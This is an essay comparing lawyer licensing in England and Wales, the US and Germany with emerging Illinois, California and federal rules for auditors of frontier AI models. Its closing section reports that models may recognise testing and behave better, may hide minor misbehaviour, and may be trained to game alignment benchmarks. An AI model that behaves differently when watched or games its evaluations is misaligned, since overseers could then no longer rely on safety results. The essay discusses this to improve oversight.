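# Licensing the People Who Sign Off on Frontier AI Safety Evaluations: Does the Lawyers' Model Fit?

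## How lawyers qualify, and the question for AI evaluators

An occupational licence is legal permission that a person or firm must have to do a given kind of work. Lawyers need one in most countries, and in many of them a law degree is not enough. Graduates must also pass a professional examination set outside the university, often have to work under experienced lawyers for a time, and must keep their knowledge up to date for as long as they hold the licence.

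People who check the safety of advanced artificial intelligence have no such fixed route into the work, but their signatures will soon carry legal weight. An Illinois law creates the role of auditor for the developers of the most capable AI models from 2028, and California will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Lawyer licensing is an obvious precedent for legislators who want some assurance that those auditors are competent. Whether it is a good precedent depends on what each part of the system does in the legal profession, and the parts serve rather different purposes.

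### How a solicitor qualifies in England and Wales

The two main kinds of lawyer in England and Wales are solicitors, who deal with clients and prepare cases, and barristers, who mostly argue them in court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) decides who may become a solicitor. Its *Qualifying as a solicitor* page lists four requirements: a degree or its equivalent, both parts of the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE), two years of work experience, and a character check.

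The degree can be in any subject, so a chemistry graduate meets the requirement as fully as a law graduate. According to the SRA's *Questions and answers* (updated 28 January 2026), an apprenticeship or professional qualification at the level of a bachelor's or master's degree also meets it, and the SRA may accept work experience instead. The degree is therefore evidence of a general education, but not of any knowledge of law.

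That falls to SQE1, the first part of the examination. It consists of two multiple-choice papers on "functioning legal knowledge", and the SRA's *Assessment regulations* require candidates to pass both. Each paper has 180 questions. *SRA gives SQE1 candidates extra six seconds per question* (Rose, 2026), on the trade news site Legal Futures, reports that this will fall to 170 in January 2027. About half of candidates pass. An assessment board resets the pass mark for each sitting to hold the standard constant when the questions get harder or easier. Candidates currently have three attempts at each component within six years. *Less pressure, more resits* (Rose, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the SRA proposed to lift that cap and let people take the two papers at separate sittings.

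SQE2 tests six practical skills, listed in the SRA's *SQE2 assessment specification*: interviewing a client and writing up the result, advocacy, case analysis, legal research, legal writing and drafting. Candidates complete four oral and twelve written exercises over five half-days, according to *What do the assessments cover?*, a guide from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. In the interview, an assessor plays the client and marks only the candidate's skill, not their legal knowledge. Solicitors mark everything else on both.

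The SQE is a two-stage examination, with a test of knowledge followed by a separate test of practical skill. How well a score in either part predicts later job performance, known as its predictive validity, is a different and harder question.

The two years of work experience can come from up to four organisations, and a solicitor or the organisation's compliance officer must confirm each period. They confirm only that the candidate did legal work that offered a chance to develop the right skills. According to the Law Society's *Requirements and cost*, the SRA does not assess the experience and uses the examinations to judge whether the candidate is competent. Under the older route, a supervisor at the firm made that judgement. A dull or badly supervised placement can presumably still count if the candidate passes the examinations.

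The character check comes last, when the candidate applies for admission. Someone with an old criminal conviction, for example, could train for years and then fail it, so the SRA offers guidance before training starts on whether a person is likely to pass. The SRA's admission regulations also require proficiency in English or Welsh. A successful applicant becomes a solicitor and in most cases then needs a practising certificate, which must be renewed every year.

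Many professions require licence holders to do continuing education to keep their licence, often for a set number of hours. Solicitors have a looser duty. The SRA's *Strengthening our continuing competence approach* (2026), a consultation that ran from 22 April to 15 July, describes it. When solicitors renew their practising certificates, they declare that they have reflected on the past year's practice, dealt with any gaps in knowledge or skill, and kept up with their legal and ethical obligations. The SRA doesn't prescribe how they do this. It can stop solicitors who fail to make the declaration from practising unsupervised, and in 2024 it restricted ten solicitors who had not convinced it that they were staying competent. It now wants to make written learning records and a yearly discussion of ethics compulsory.

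The Statement of Solicitor Competence lists the skills, knowledge and behaviour that the SRA expects of every solicitor. Examiners draw on it for the SQE, and solicitors can use it afterwards to find their weaknesses. The SRA can revise the statement when the work changes. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) describes a plan to add provisions on AI and supervision and to strengthen those on ethics. Anyone designing an examination for AI auditors would need a similar document before writing any questions.

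### Why practical training stands apart from the degree

British lawyers distinguish an academic stage, the university degree or its equivalent, from a vocational stage, the practical training and examination outside the degree that lead to a licence. Both parts of the SQE belong to the vocational stage in this sense, even though SQE1 tests knowledge. The Committee on Legal Education, chaired by the judge Roger Ormrod, gave this division its standard form in its March 1971 report, known as the Ormrod Report.

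The Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, announced the committee to Parliament in December 1967. Its first task was to get the bodies engaged in legal education to co-operate better (Hansard, 1967). In the system that *English Legal Education* (Thomas and Mungham, 1972) describes, a law degree alone did not entitle anyone to practise, and only about 40% of new solicitors had one. The main training was "articles", an apprenticeship of two years for graduates and up to four for everyone else. Aspiring solicitors also sat the Law Society's own examinations, usually after a six-month cramming course that rewarded memory and stamina. Practitioners distrusted academics. Lord Justice Diplock, quoted in the same work, thought that teaching law philosophically or sociologically would not teach anyone to think as a lawyer.

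So education and training were already separate, and Ormrod's committee gave each a definite job. ACLEC, the Lord Chancellor's later advisory committee on legal education, summarised the scheme in 1996. At the academic stage, a student would cover five core subjects (constitutional law, contract, tort, land law and criminal law) and learn enough about legal principles and sources to "discover for himself, with reasonable accuracy" the law on any problem likely to come up in the early years of practice. This guarantee is modest but sensible, because nobody can know all the law and much of what a student memorises will change. The committee also thought that the professional bodies should not dictate the contents of the degree.

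The case for a separate vocational stage rested partly on the state of the apprenticeship. Wilson's (1971) *Reflections on the Ormrod Committee Report* lists the committee's complaints: places were hard to find, it was difficult to see a broad range of practice, and too few of the lawyers in charge were able and willing to teach. Universities had also been shaping their courses to win students exemptions from the professional examinations, and they could stop doing so if somebody else taught practice. The committee wanted the vocational course to consist largely of practical exercises, with lectures "kept to the absolute minimum", as quoted in the *Literature Review* of the Legal Education and Training Review (LETR), which the regulators commissioned four decades later. The course was meant to ensure that every newcomer had practised the ordinary tasks of the job under instruction, however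 good or bad the placement that followed.

The majority of the Ormrod committee wanted universities to run the vocational stage as well as the academic one, because universities employed people who taught for a living. They also hoped to integrate the two stages as far as possible. A minority preferred the profession's own schools, arguing that practitioners were the experts in practice and should control how newcomers learned it. Wilson had little patience with the minority's confidence in those schools, whose staff had been hired for quite different work, but he also doubted that the majority would easily find the teachers it needed.

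The professions followed the minority's view, for reasons that ACLEC sets out. The barristers' governing body did not accept a merger of the two stages in universities. The Law Society said a new course would be difficult to fund, and a 1974 survey found substantial opposition among solicitors to replacing articles. In 1988 another committee, under Lady Marre, opposed a combined four-year university course, again partly because of money. So the professional qualification outside the degree, the feature of the lawyers' model that looks most like a principle, owes a good deal to cost and to the preferences of existing practitioners, and nobody had shown that it produced better lawyers.

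The division has had critics ever since. LETR's review cites several, including the Canadian law professor Harry Arthurs, who predicted in 1971 that students would go from abstract debate to nearly clerical work and become discouraged. The education researcher Michael Eraut argued more generally that professionals rarely use academic knowledge in the form they learned it and have to rework it for each new setting. If Eraut is right, a good mark in a knowledge test is only limited evidence of how a person will handle a real case, so a separate test of skill seems warranted wherever the teaching happens.

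From 1993, the vocational stage consisted of a one-year Legal Practice Course, which replaced the Law Society's finals course, and a two-year training contract with a firm, according to LETR's *The current LSET systems*. More than 30 institutions taught the course, and each wrote and marked its own assessments. Pass rates ranged from below 30% to 100%, and the SRA has admitted that it could not explain the difference. It also could not be sure that supervisors at more than 2,000 firms, who decided whether each trainee was fit to practise, were applying the same standard. This uncertainty about standards was the main argument for the SQE, which began in September 2021. People who had started on the old route before then have until 31 December 2032 to finish it.

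The reform also changed what guarantees that new lawyers know the law. Ormrod's committee had relied on a law degree, or a two-year conversion course for graduates in other subjects. The SRA now requires neither and relies on the examination to test both knowledge and skill, letting candidates prepare however they like.

### How other places license lawyers

American states rely much more on law schools. In most, a candidate needs a three-year postgraduate law degree from a school the American Bar Association has approved. The candidate must then pass a character review and the state's bar examination, which usually takes two days. Most states require no apprenticeship, so a new lawyer may hold a full licence without having worked in a law office.

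Wisconsin goes further and lets graduates of the state's two law schools, at the University of Wisconsin and Marquette University, join the bar without taking the exam. They must have taken the prescribed courses, earned adequate grades in them and passed the character review. Lawyers call this "diploma privilege". The state trusts these schools and can influence their curriculum, which is easier when there are only two.

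Germany examines aspiring lawyers twice, with practical training in between. Law students take the first examination at the end of university. State examiners set and mark most of it, and the university examines a specialist subject that counts for 30%. Graduates then spend two years in paid practical training, moving between a civil court, a prosecutor's office or criminal court, a public authority and a law firm. Those who then pass a second state examination are qualified to be judges, and the same qualification admits them to practise as lawyers.

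Each of these systems omits something that another treats as essential. Wisconsin does not require graduates of its own law schools to take an examination, most American states do not require an apprenticeship, and England and Wales do not require a law degree. A legislator who wanted to license AI evaluators the way lawyers are licensed would therefore first have to decide which of these requirements to adopt.

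### Licence, certification, registration and accreditation

A licence is the strongest legal tool for vouching for competence, but it bars unlicensed people only from the work it covers. In England and Wales, for example, it is an offence to conduct litigation without authorisation, but anyone can give general legal advice, and many people without a legal qualification sell it.

Certification shows the public that a person has demonstrated competence, but people without it can still do the work. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of whether checking AI systems should become a profession, notes that certification usually involves training and an examination. For example, employers value the Certified Information Systems Auditor credential, which the professional association ISACA awards, but a person can audit a company's computer systems without it.

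Registration is entry on an official list. It lets a regulator see who is doing the work and may involve no test of competence. California requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

Accreditation applies to organisations. An official body assesses whether a laboratory, auditing firm or certifier is competent to do its work. Groves and colleagues give the United Kingdom Accreditation Service as the British example. Everyday usage is looser. For example, the Law Society's "family law accreditation" is for individual lawyers, so it is a certification as defined above.

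### What an AI auditor would be signing

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so some laws instead go by the amount of computation used to train the model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations.

A safety evaluation tests whether such a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm, or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators might put a model in a simulated company network and see whether it can break into the protected machines. They might also send it thousands of disguised requests for help with a biological weapon and count how often it complies. The result measures the model under particular conditions.

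An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or of its compliance with the law. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for hacking ability and to hold back any model that scores above a certain level. An auditor would check whether the company ran the tests, whether the scores support what it has said about them, and whether it kept its promise about release. The auditor may rerun some evaluations or commission new ones, but much of the work is reading records and questioning staff. A company can pass an audit of its compliance with a safety policy that was too weak, and evaluators can measure a model carefully without knowing whether its developer acted on the result.

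Groves and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to include a technical audit that measures a system's accuracy or bias, which is close to an evaluation. They also sort the work by independence. A company that assesses its own products does first-party work, an outside auditor under contract to the company does second-party work, and a reviewer with no contract with the company does third-party work. People often call both outside arrangements an "independent audit", so readers can't tell from the phrase alone who is paying.

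The lead auditor directs an audit and signs its report. The sign-off is the lead auditor's signed statement that the audit, or an evaluation, supports its conclusion. Some proposals assign the checking to an independent verification organization (IVO), which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers. A licence could in principle apply to the organisation, the person who signs, or both.

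There is little agreement yet on what an AI evaluator should know. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or close to the field. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify it. The sample is small, but this is roughly the disagreement one would expect in an occupation with no equivalent of the solicitors' competence statement.

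A licence to sign frontier AI audits would restrict only who may sign them. Anyone could still test AI models and publish what they find, much as unlicensed people in England may give legal advice. Should a person have to pass a two-stage examination before signing, and keep training afterwards to stay competent, as lawyers do?

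## What an auditor signs under current laws and proposals

Legislators who want to reserve an activity for licence holders must first define it. For AI auditors, the obvious candidate is signing the audit report. But a signature can certify that the auditor followed the auditing rules, that a company did what it promised, or that a model is safe enough to release, and someone competent to certify one of these may not be competent to certify another.

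Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Two members of Congress have proposed a national scheme, and a leading AI developer has published its own ideas for one. The schemes differ widely on what auditors should vouch for. They contain very little about what the person who signs should know, or how anyone would check that knowledge.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state to regulate developers of frontier models, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the other provisions closely follow the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).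 An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, included an annual audit of large developers, according to *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's legislators later removed that requirement, and New York's dropped a similar clause.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit only of a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total. A start-up with less revenue that trained such a model on investors' money would have to publish some basic information about the model but would not need an auditor.

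From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with one section of the Act. That section mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. An auditor in Illinois therefore has no reason to check whether a chatbot is biased or gives bad medical advice.

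The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The legislature let the company decide what the framework says on most of these topics. The Act does not list tests that a model must pass or set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

The auditor's report must contain:

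- a description of whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
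- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor used
- the signature of the lead auditor "certifying the results of the audit"

"Certifying" here means vouching for the results. It has nothing to do with certification of the auditor's own competence.

### Compliance is different from safety

The lead auditor signs to certify that a company did, or did not, substantially comply. Suppose a developer's framework counts a model as dangerous only if it can take a complete beginner through every step of making a biological weapon. Many biologists would find that threshold far too lax, because they would already be alarmed by a model that could help a trained chemist past two or three difficult steps. But if the company tested its models against the threshold, recorded the results and acted on them as it had promised, the auditor should report that it complied. The report's recommendations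 also cover only how the company can comply better. The auditor is free to add that the threshold is poor, but the Act doesn't require it.

One requirement makes it hard for the auditor to avoid the question of how dangerous a model is. The same section of the Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models, and the audit covers the whole section. If a developer announces that its new model gives no meaningful help to weapon-makers, the auditor has to decide whether the tests behind the announcement support it. The Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor doesn't have to establish that the announcement is true. But judging whether it was reasonable still takes someone who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. An accountant with no experience of AI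 testing could probably check many of the other requirements, but would be a poor choice to check this one alone.

The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and file an annual disclosure statement, but these duties are in sections the audit does not cover. Unless the company's own framework repeats them, a lead auditor could truthfully certify substantial compliance at a company that had broken all three.

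A framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. But nobody has to sign those evaluations. If Illinois licensed lead auditors, the licensing requirement would not cover the evaluators whose results the auditors rely on.

The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Outsiders have only the auditor's word for the redacted parts, which seems to be the best argument for caring who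 the lead auditor is.

### What Illinois requires of the auditor

The Illinois Act requires the third party to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". It specifies only that this includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The requirement applies to whoever the developer retains, normally a firm. A firm can meet that specific part by having hired such experts, and the lead auditor need not be one of them. The Act does not define "lead auditor", and it requires no degree, examination or training of anyone.

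It also gives no official the job of approving auditors in advance. The developer chooses its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A developer that fails to have the required audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. If a developer hired an obviously incompetent firm, the Attorney General could perhaps argue that it had not had the required audit, but this would be the first official check on the firm's competence, and it would come after the firm had signed.

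Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, generally accepted auditing standards are an established body of rules that an accountant can look up. Frontier AI has no equivalent. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations, which opposed an auditing bill, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These groups had a reason to stress the problem, but Anthropic (2026), which develops frontier models and publicly supported the Illinois bill, also concedes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that a mature ecosystem of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The first lead auditors in Illinois will probably have to choose their own standards and defend the choice.

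### California's register of auditors

California enacted two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates the auditors, and SB 813 lets some of them apply for a special status. Neither bill requires any company to have an audit.

Under AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" unless they are registered. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The definition covers much more than frontier safety. An auditor who checks whether a hiring tool's controls meet a California employment rule would presumably have to register too.

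It is less clear whether an Illinois audit counts. "State law" in a California statute normally means California's law, and auditors must tell the agency which California laws they audit under, so an audit that covers only compliance with the Illinois Act appears to be exempt. But a large developer would probably want one audit to cover its duties in both states, since both require a published safety framework. The auditor would then need to register.

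To join the register, an auditor gives its business name and contact details, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name any auditing standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. The auditor must also list any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds, but it need not hold any. The agency must display a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. The ban on unregistered auditing gives the register the legal force of a licence, but the register does not test competence, so a novice with a plausible operating procedure could apparently join it.

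California auditors also sign a different statement from auditors in Illinois. A registered auditor must give the client a report with the results and the evidence for them, any deficiencies, and the limits of the audit, including gaps in the auditor's access or information. The report ends with a signed and dated statement that the auditor conducted the audit in accordance with AB 1405. The auditor is therefore attesting to how the audit was done, rather than to its findings as in Illinois. An "AI auditor" in California can be a person, a partnership or a corporation, so the law does not clearly make any individual answerable for the statement.

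AB 1405 requires the people assigned to an audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to perform it, including any specialised expertise. Under the lawyers' system, by contrast, each solicitor has to pass every part of the examination. A team standard suits the work better in one respect, because few people know enough about biological weapons, computer security and auditing to cover a frontier model alone. But the auditing firm decides whether its own team meets the standard, and the agency would normally learn of a mistake only from a complaint.

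The agency could go further without new legislation. It may make regulations to carry out the law, and registered auditors must follow both the law's conflict-of-interest rules and any additional professional standards on competence that the agency adopts. The agency might be able to use these powers to require an examination, though the wording does not settle whether a "standard" can include one.

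### The exception for accountants

Under AB 1405, accountants must register like other auditors, but they can meet its independence and competence requirements by following their own profession's rules. To qualify, an auditor must hold a licence from the California Board of Accountancy, or a firm must hold its permit. Their reports then also count as adequate if they address the required subject matter. The profession's rules include the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and its attestation standards, which govern how accountants report on matters other than financial statements. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the accountancy board.

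The exception makes some sense because certified public accountants have passed a demanding examination, belong to a profession with disciplinary powers, and already do work that resembles much of an AI compliance audit. But the examination covers accounting, auditing, tax and business, and a candidate can pass it without knowing how to tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability. Their code forbids them to take on work they are not competent to do, but on frontier AI they judge their own competence, much as everyone else on the register does.

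The exception could also let accountants argue that they are exempt from any examination in AI evaluation that the agency later requires. The agency could require one through its power to set additional competence standards, but the law deems accountants to have satisfied the duty to follow those standards. Legislators who wanted every signer to pass the same test would probably have to amend this part of the law.

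### California's verification organisations

Under SB 813, auditors can choose to seek designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

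An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The statute does not define sufficient expertise, so the agency could decide that it means a doctorate, five years of testing models or a pass in a future exam. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

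A designated IVO sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, methods and funding. SB 813 does not require the IVO to sign an opinion on any particular model, and developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit that followed a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive.

Earlier drafts of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, were much bolder. They would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify the safety of AI models themselves. A certificate would have given the developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Such a certificate would have been worth a great deal of money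 to a developer, so it would have mattered a lot whether the issuer was competent and honest.

By July 2026 the bill had changed again. It would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would have set out what a system needed to comply with California law, and an "advanced safety standard" would have described systems that went substantially beyond that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" because they would have applied the advanced standard. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge technical standards across every industry that uses AI.

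The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two tiers. Without the advanced standard, anyone hoping to examine auditors loses a possible starting point for something like the solicitors' competence statement. Instead, each IVO proposes its own methods and the agency judges them one application at a time, so two IVOs could assess the same model in quite different ways and both keep their designation.

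### Federal proposals to license organisations

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would license IVOs nationally. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the director of a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation issue the licences. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year, according to the California committee's summary.

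These IVOs would audit whether a developer had complied with the Act, much as in Illinois, and assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. The draft defines good enough as mitigation that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That assessment goes far beyond a compliance opinion, because an IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-thousand chance that the same model helps someone start an epidemic. Technical skill helps in estimating the risk but not in deciding how much risk the drugs are worth, and it is hard to see how a professional examination could help with that decision either.

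To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan of its benchmarks and methods, including how it would keep them up to date. The director would have to find that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. The director would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The rule on obsolete methods has roughly the same purpose as continuing education for lawyers.

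Obernolte and Trahan then introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text is dated 22 July, separates audits from assessments. Every large frontier developer would need an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework. The definition of an assessment by a licensed IVO would cover only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years.

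For the compliance audit, the bill repeats the Illinois wording on competence almost exactly. For the IVO licence, it goes a little further than the June draft by also requiring the applicant's plan to describe the technical qualifications of the staff and subcontractors who will do the assessments. An Under Secretary of Commerce, advised by expert panels, would review these descriptions when deciding on the licence. This review of written descriptions is the closest either federal text comes to examining individuals.

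The bill would also let an IVO keep its licence after a model it had verified proved unsafe, if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That seems fair, since an IVO can't force a developer to act.

### Anthropic's framework and the European code

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026 mainly for the US federal government, proposes that developers regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to examine their models and safeguards. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, assessing how rigorous the analysis was and whether the redactions were appropriate, and stating whether the evaluator disagreed with any important claim, especially about the overall risk level.

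Such a review is an expert opinion on the substance of the developer's argument. It would be more useful to the public than a finding of compliance, because the evaluator could call a threshold too lax even if the company had kept to it. It is also much harder to standardise, because two competent evaluators could read the same report and disagree about the risk. An examiner would therefore have to mark a candidate's reasoning more than the conclusion.

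Anthropic recommends "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators" and publishing standards for them. Elsewhere it treats licensing as one of several options. A government agency could instead rate evaluators, set standards for their qualifications, or review each one's record. Anthropic also suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. Its support for outside evaluators deserves some weight because it would be subject to these rules, but it has left the details that would burden it most for others to decide. The framework's recommendations on evaluators do not mention an examination or specify whether a person or an organisation would hold the licence.

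The European Union's approach is less formal. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, expects outside evaluators of the most capable models to have expertise in the relevant kind of risk, experience testing models, and the ability to keep sensitive information secure. These criteria describe the evaluator's expertise more directly than the Illinois Act does, but the developer decides whether an evaluator meets them. A developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one may, under certain conditions, proceed without one.

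### Who signs, and on what proof of competence

| Law or proposal | Who signs or reports | What they vouch for | Proof of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Lead auditor, by name | The results of an audit of compliance | "Demonstrated competence" of the third party, including experience of engaging technical experts |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Registered auditor, which may be a firm | That the audit followed the law's requirements | Registration, and a team that collectively has the necessary skills; accountants follow their own profession's rules |
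| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Designated IVO | Its own standards and methods, in an annual report | The agency's review of its qualifications, staff and methods |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed IVO | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | A federal licence based on its independence and plan |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Third-party auditor | Compliance with the developer's framework | Almost the same wording as Illinois |
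| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Licensed IVO | Whether safeguards are adequate | A federal licence, with a review of staff qualifications |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator | An opinion on the developer's risk report | Open; licensing is one option |
| EU code of practice | External evaluator | The results of model evaluations | Relevant expertise and experience, as judged by the developer |

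None of these laws and proposals includes a bar-style examination for individuals. They also don't require the signer to hold a particular degree or keep training afterwards, although accountants in California must meet their own profession's requirements. Where they describe licensing in any detail, the licence is for an organisation.

Opponents of AB 1405 came closest to calling for individual credentials. In the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations wanted auditors to be "standards-bound professionals" with "appropriate certification confirming their credentials". They did not propose an examination either. Their demand should not be dismissed, even though it is also a convenient reason to put off audits when hardly any suitable certification exists. Illinois is going to publish reports signed by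 a named person, and so far the state has no way of knowing beforehand whether that person can do the job.

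## Whether safety evaluations can support a signed opinion

A licence vouches for a person's judgment, but even an excellent auditor can truthfully sign only what the evidence supports. For a frontier model, a law might ask for any of three statements:

- the developer followed its own safety framework
- the evaluators ran the safety tests properly
- the model's risk is acceptable

A competent person can often sign the statement about compliance today, and can sign the statement about testing if it names the tests and their limits. An expert can also give a reasoned opinion on the risk, but the science is too weak for anyone to certify that the risk is acceptable.

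An auditor can check most of a company's promises by reading its records and questioning its staff, but compliance is harder to judge when a duty depends on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can count as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, among other ways, if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out that level. An auditor could check what OpenAI did next, but couldn't have determined from its records whether Astra was Critical.

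To vouch for the tests, an auditor needs the prompts and settings, full transcripts of what the model did, the number of attempts, and the time and computing power allowed for each. Rerunning a few tests also helps, since the records may not reveal a mistake the evaluators missed.

An opinion on risk needs all of this, plus estimates of who might misuse the model, how well the safeguards would hold, and how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Somebody also has to decide how much risk to accept, which is not a technical question.

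### What the tests can miss

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Four problems matter most to anyone who has to sign an opinion.

Evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do, a task they call "elicitation". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had three OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a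 Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the older model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

A success is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, partly because a capable model can fail by chance. A model that succeeds in 22% of its attempts still has about a one in twenty chance of failing twelve times in a row. An attacker who can make a hundred attempts would probably succeed at least once even if the model's success rate were far below 22%.

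The security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra, in September. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, the same model had beaten AISI's hardened network in all eleven completed runs. The targets were different, so both results can be right. But an auditor who had restated Irregular's finding as "this model cannot break into a hardened network" would have signed a false statement.

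A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. This matters most for alignment tests, which measure a model's tendency to deceive people or exceed its instructions, because good behaviour during the test is what evaluators are measuring. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests (METR, 2026). It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that there was more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to know whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

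Individual test items can be faulty too. In a cyber test in July 2026, AISI misconfigured some of the prompts, which led the model to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task without going beyond what the task allowed. A low score on such an item reflects the faulty prompt. Similar errors can affect softer evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a survey of how its staff used a model. This would hardly matter in a large survey, but METR also thought the sample was too small.

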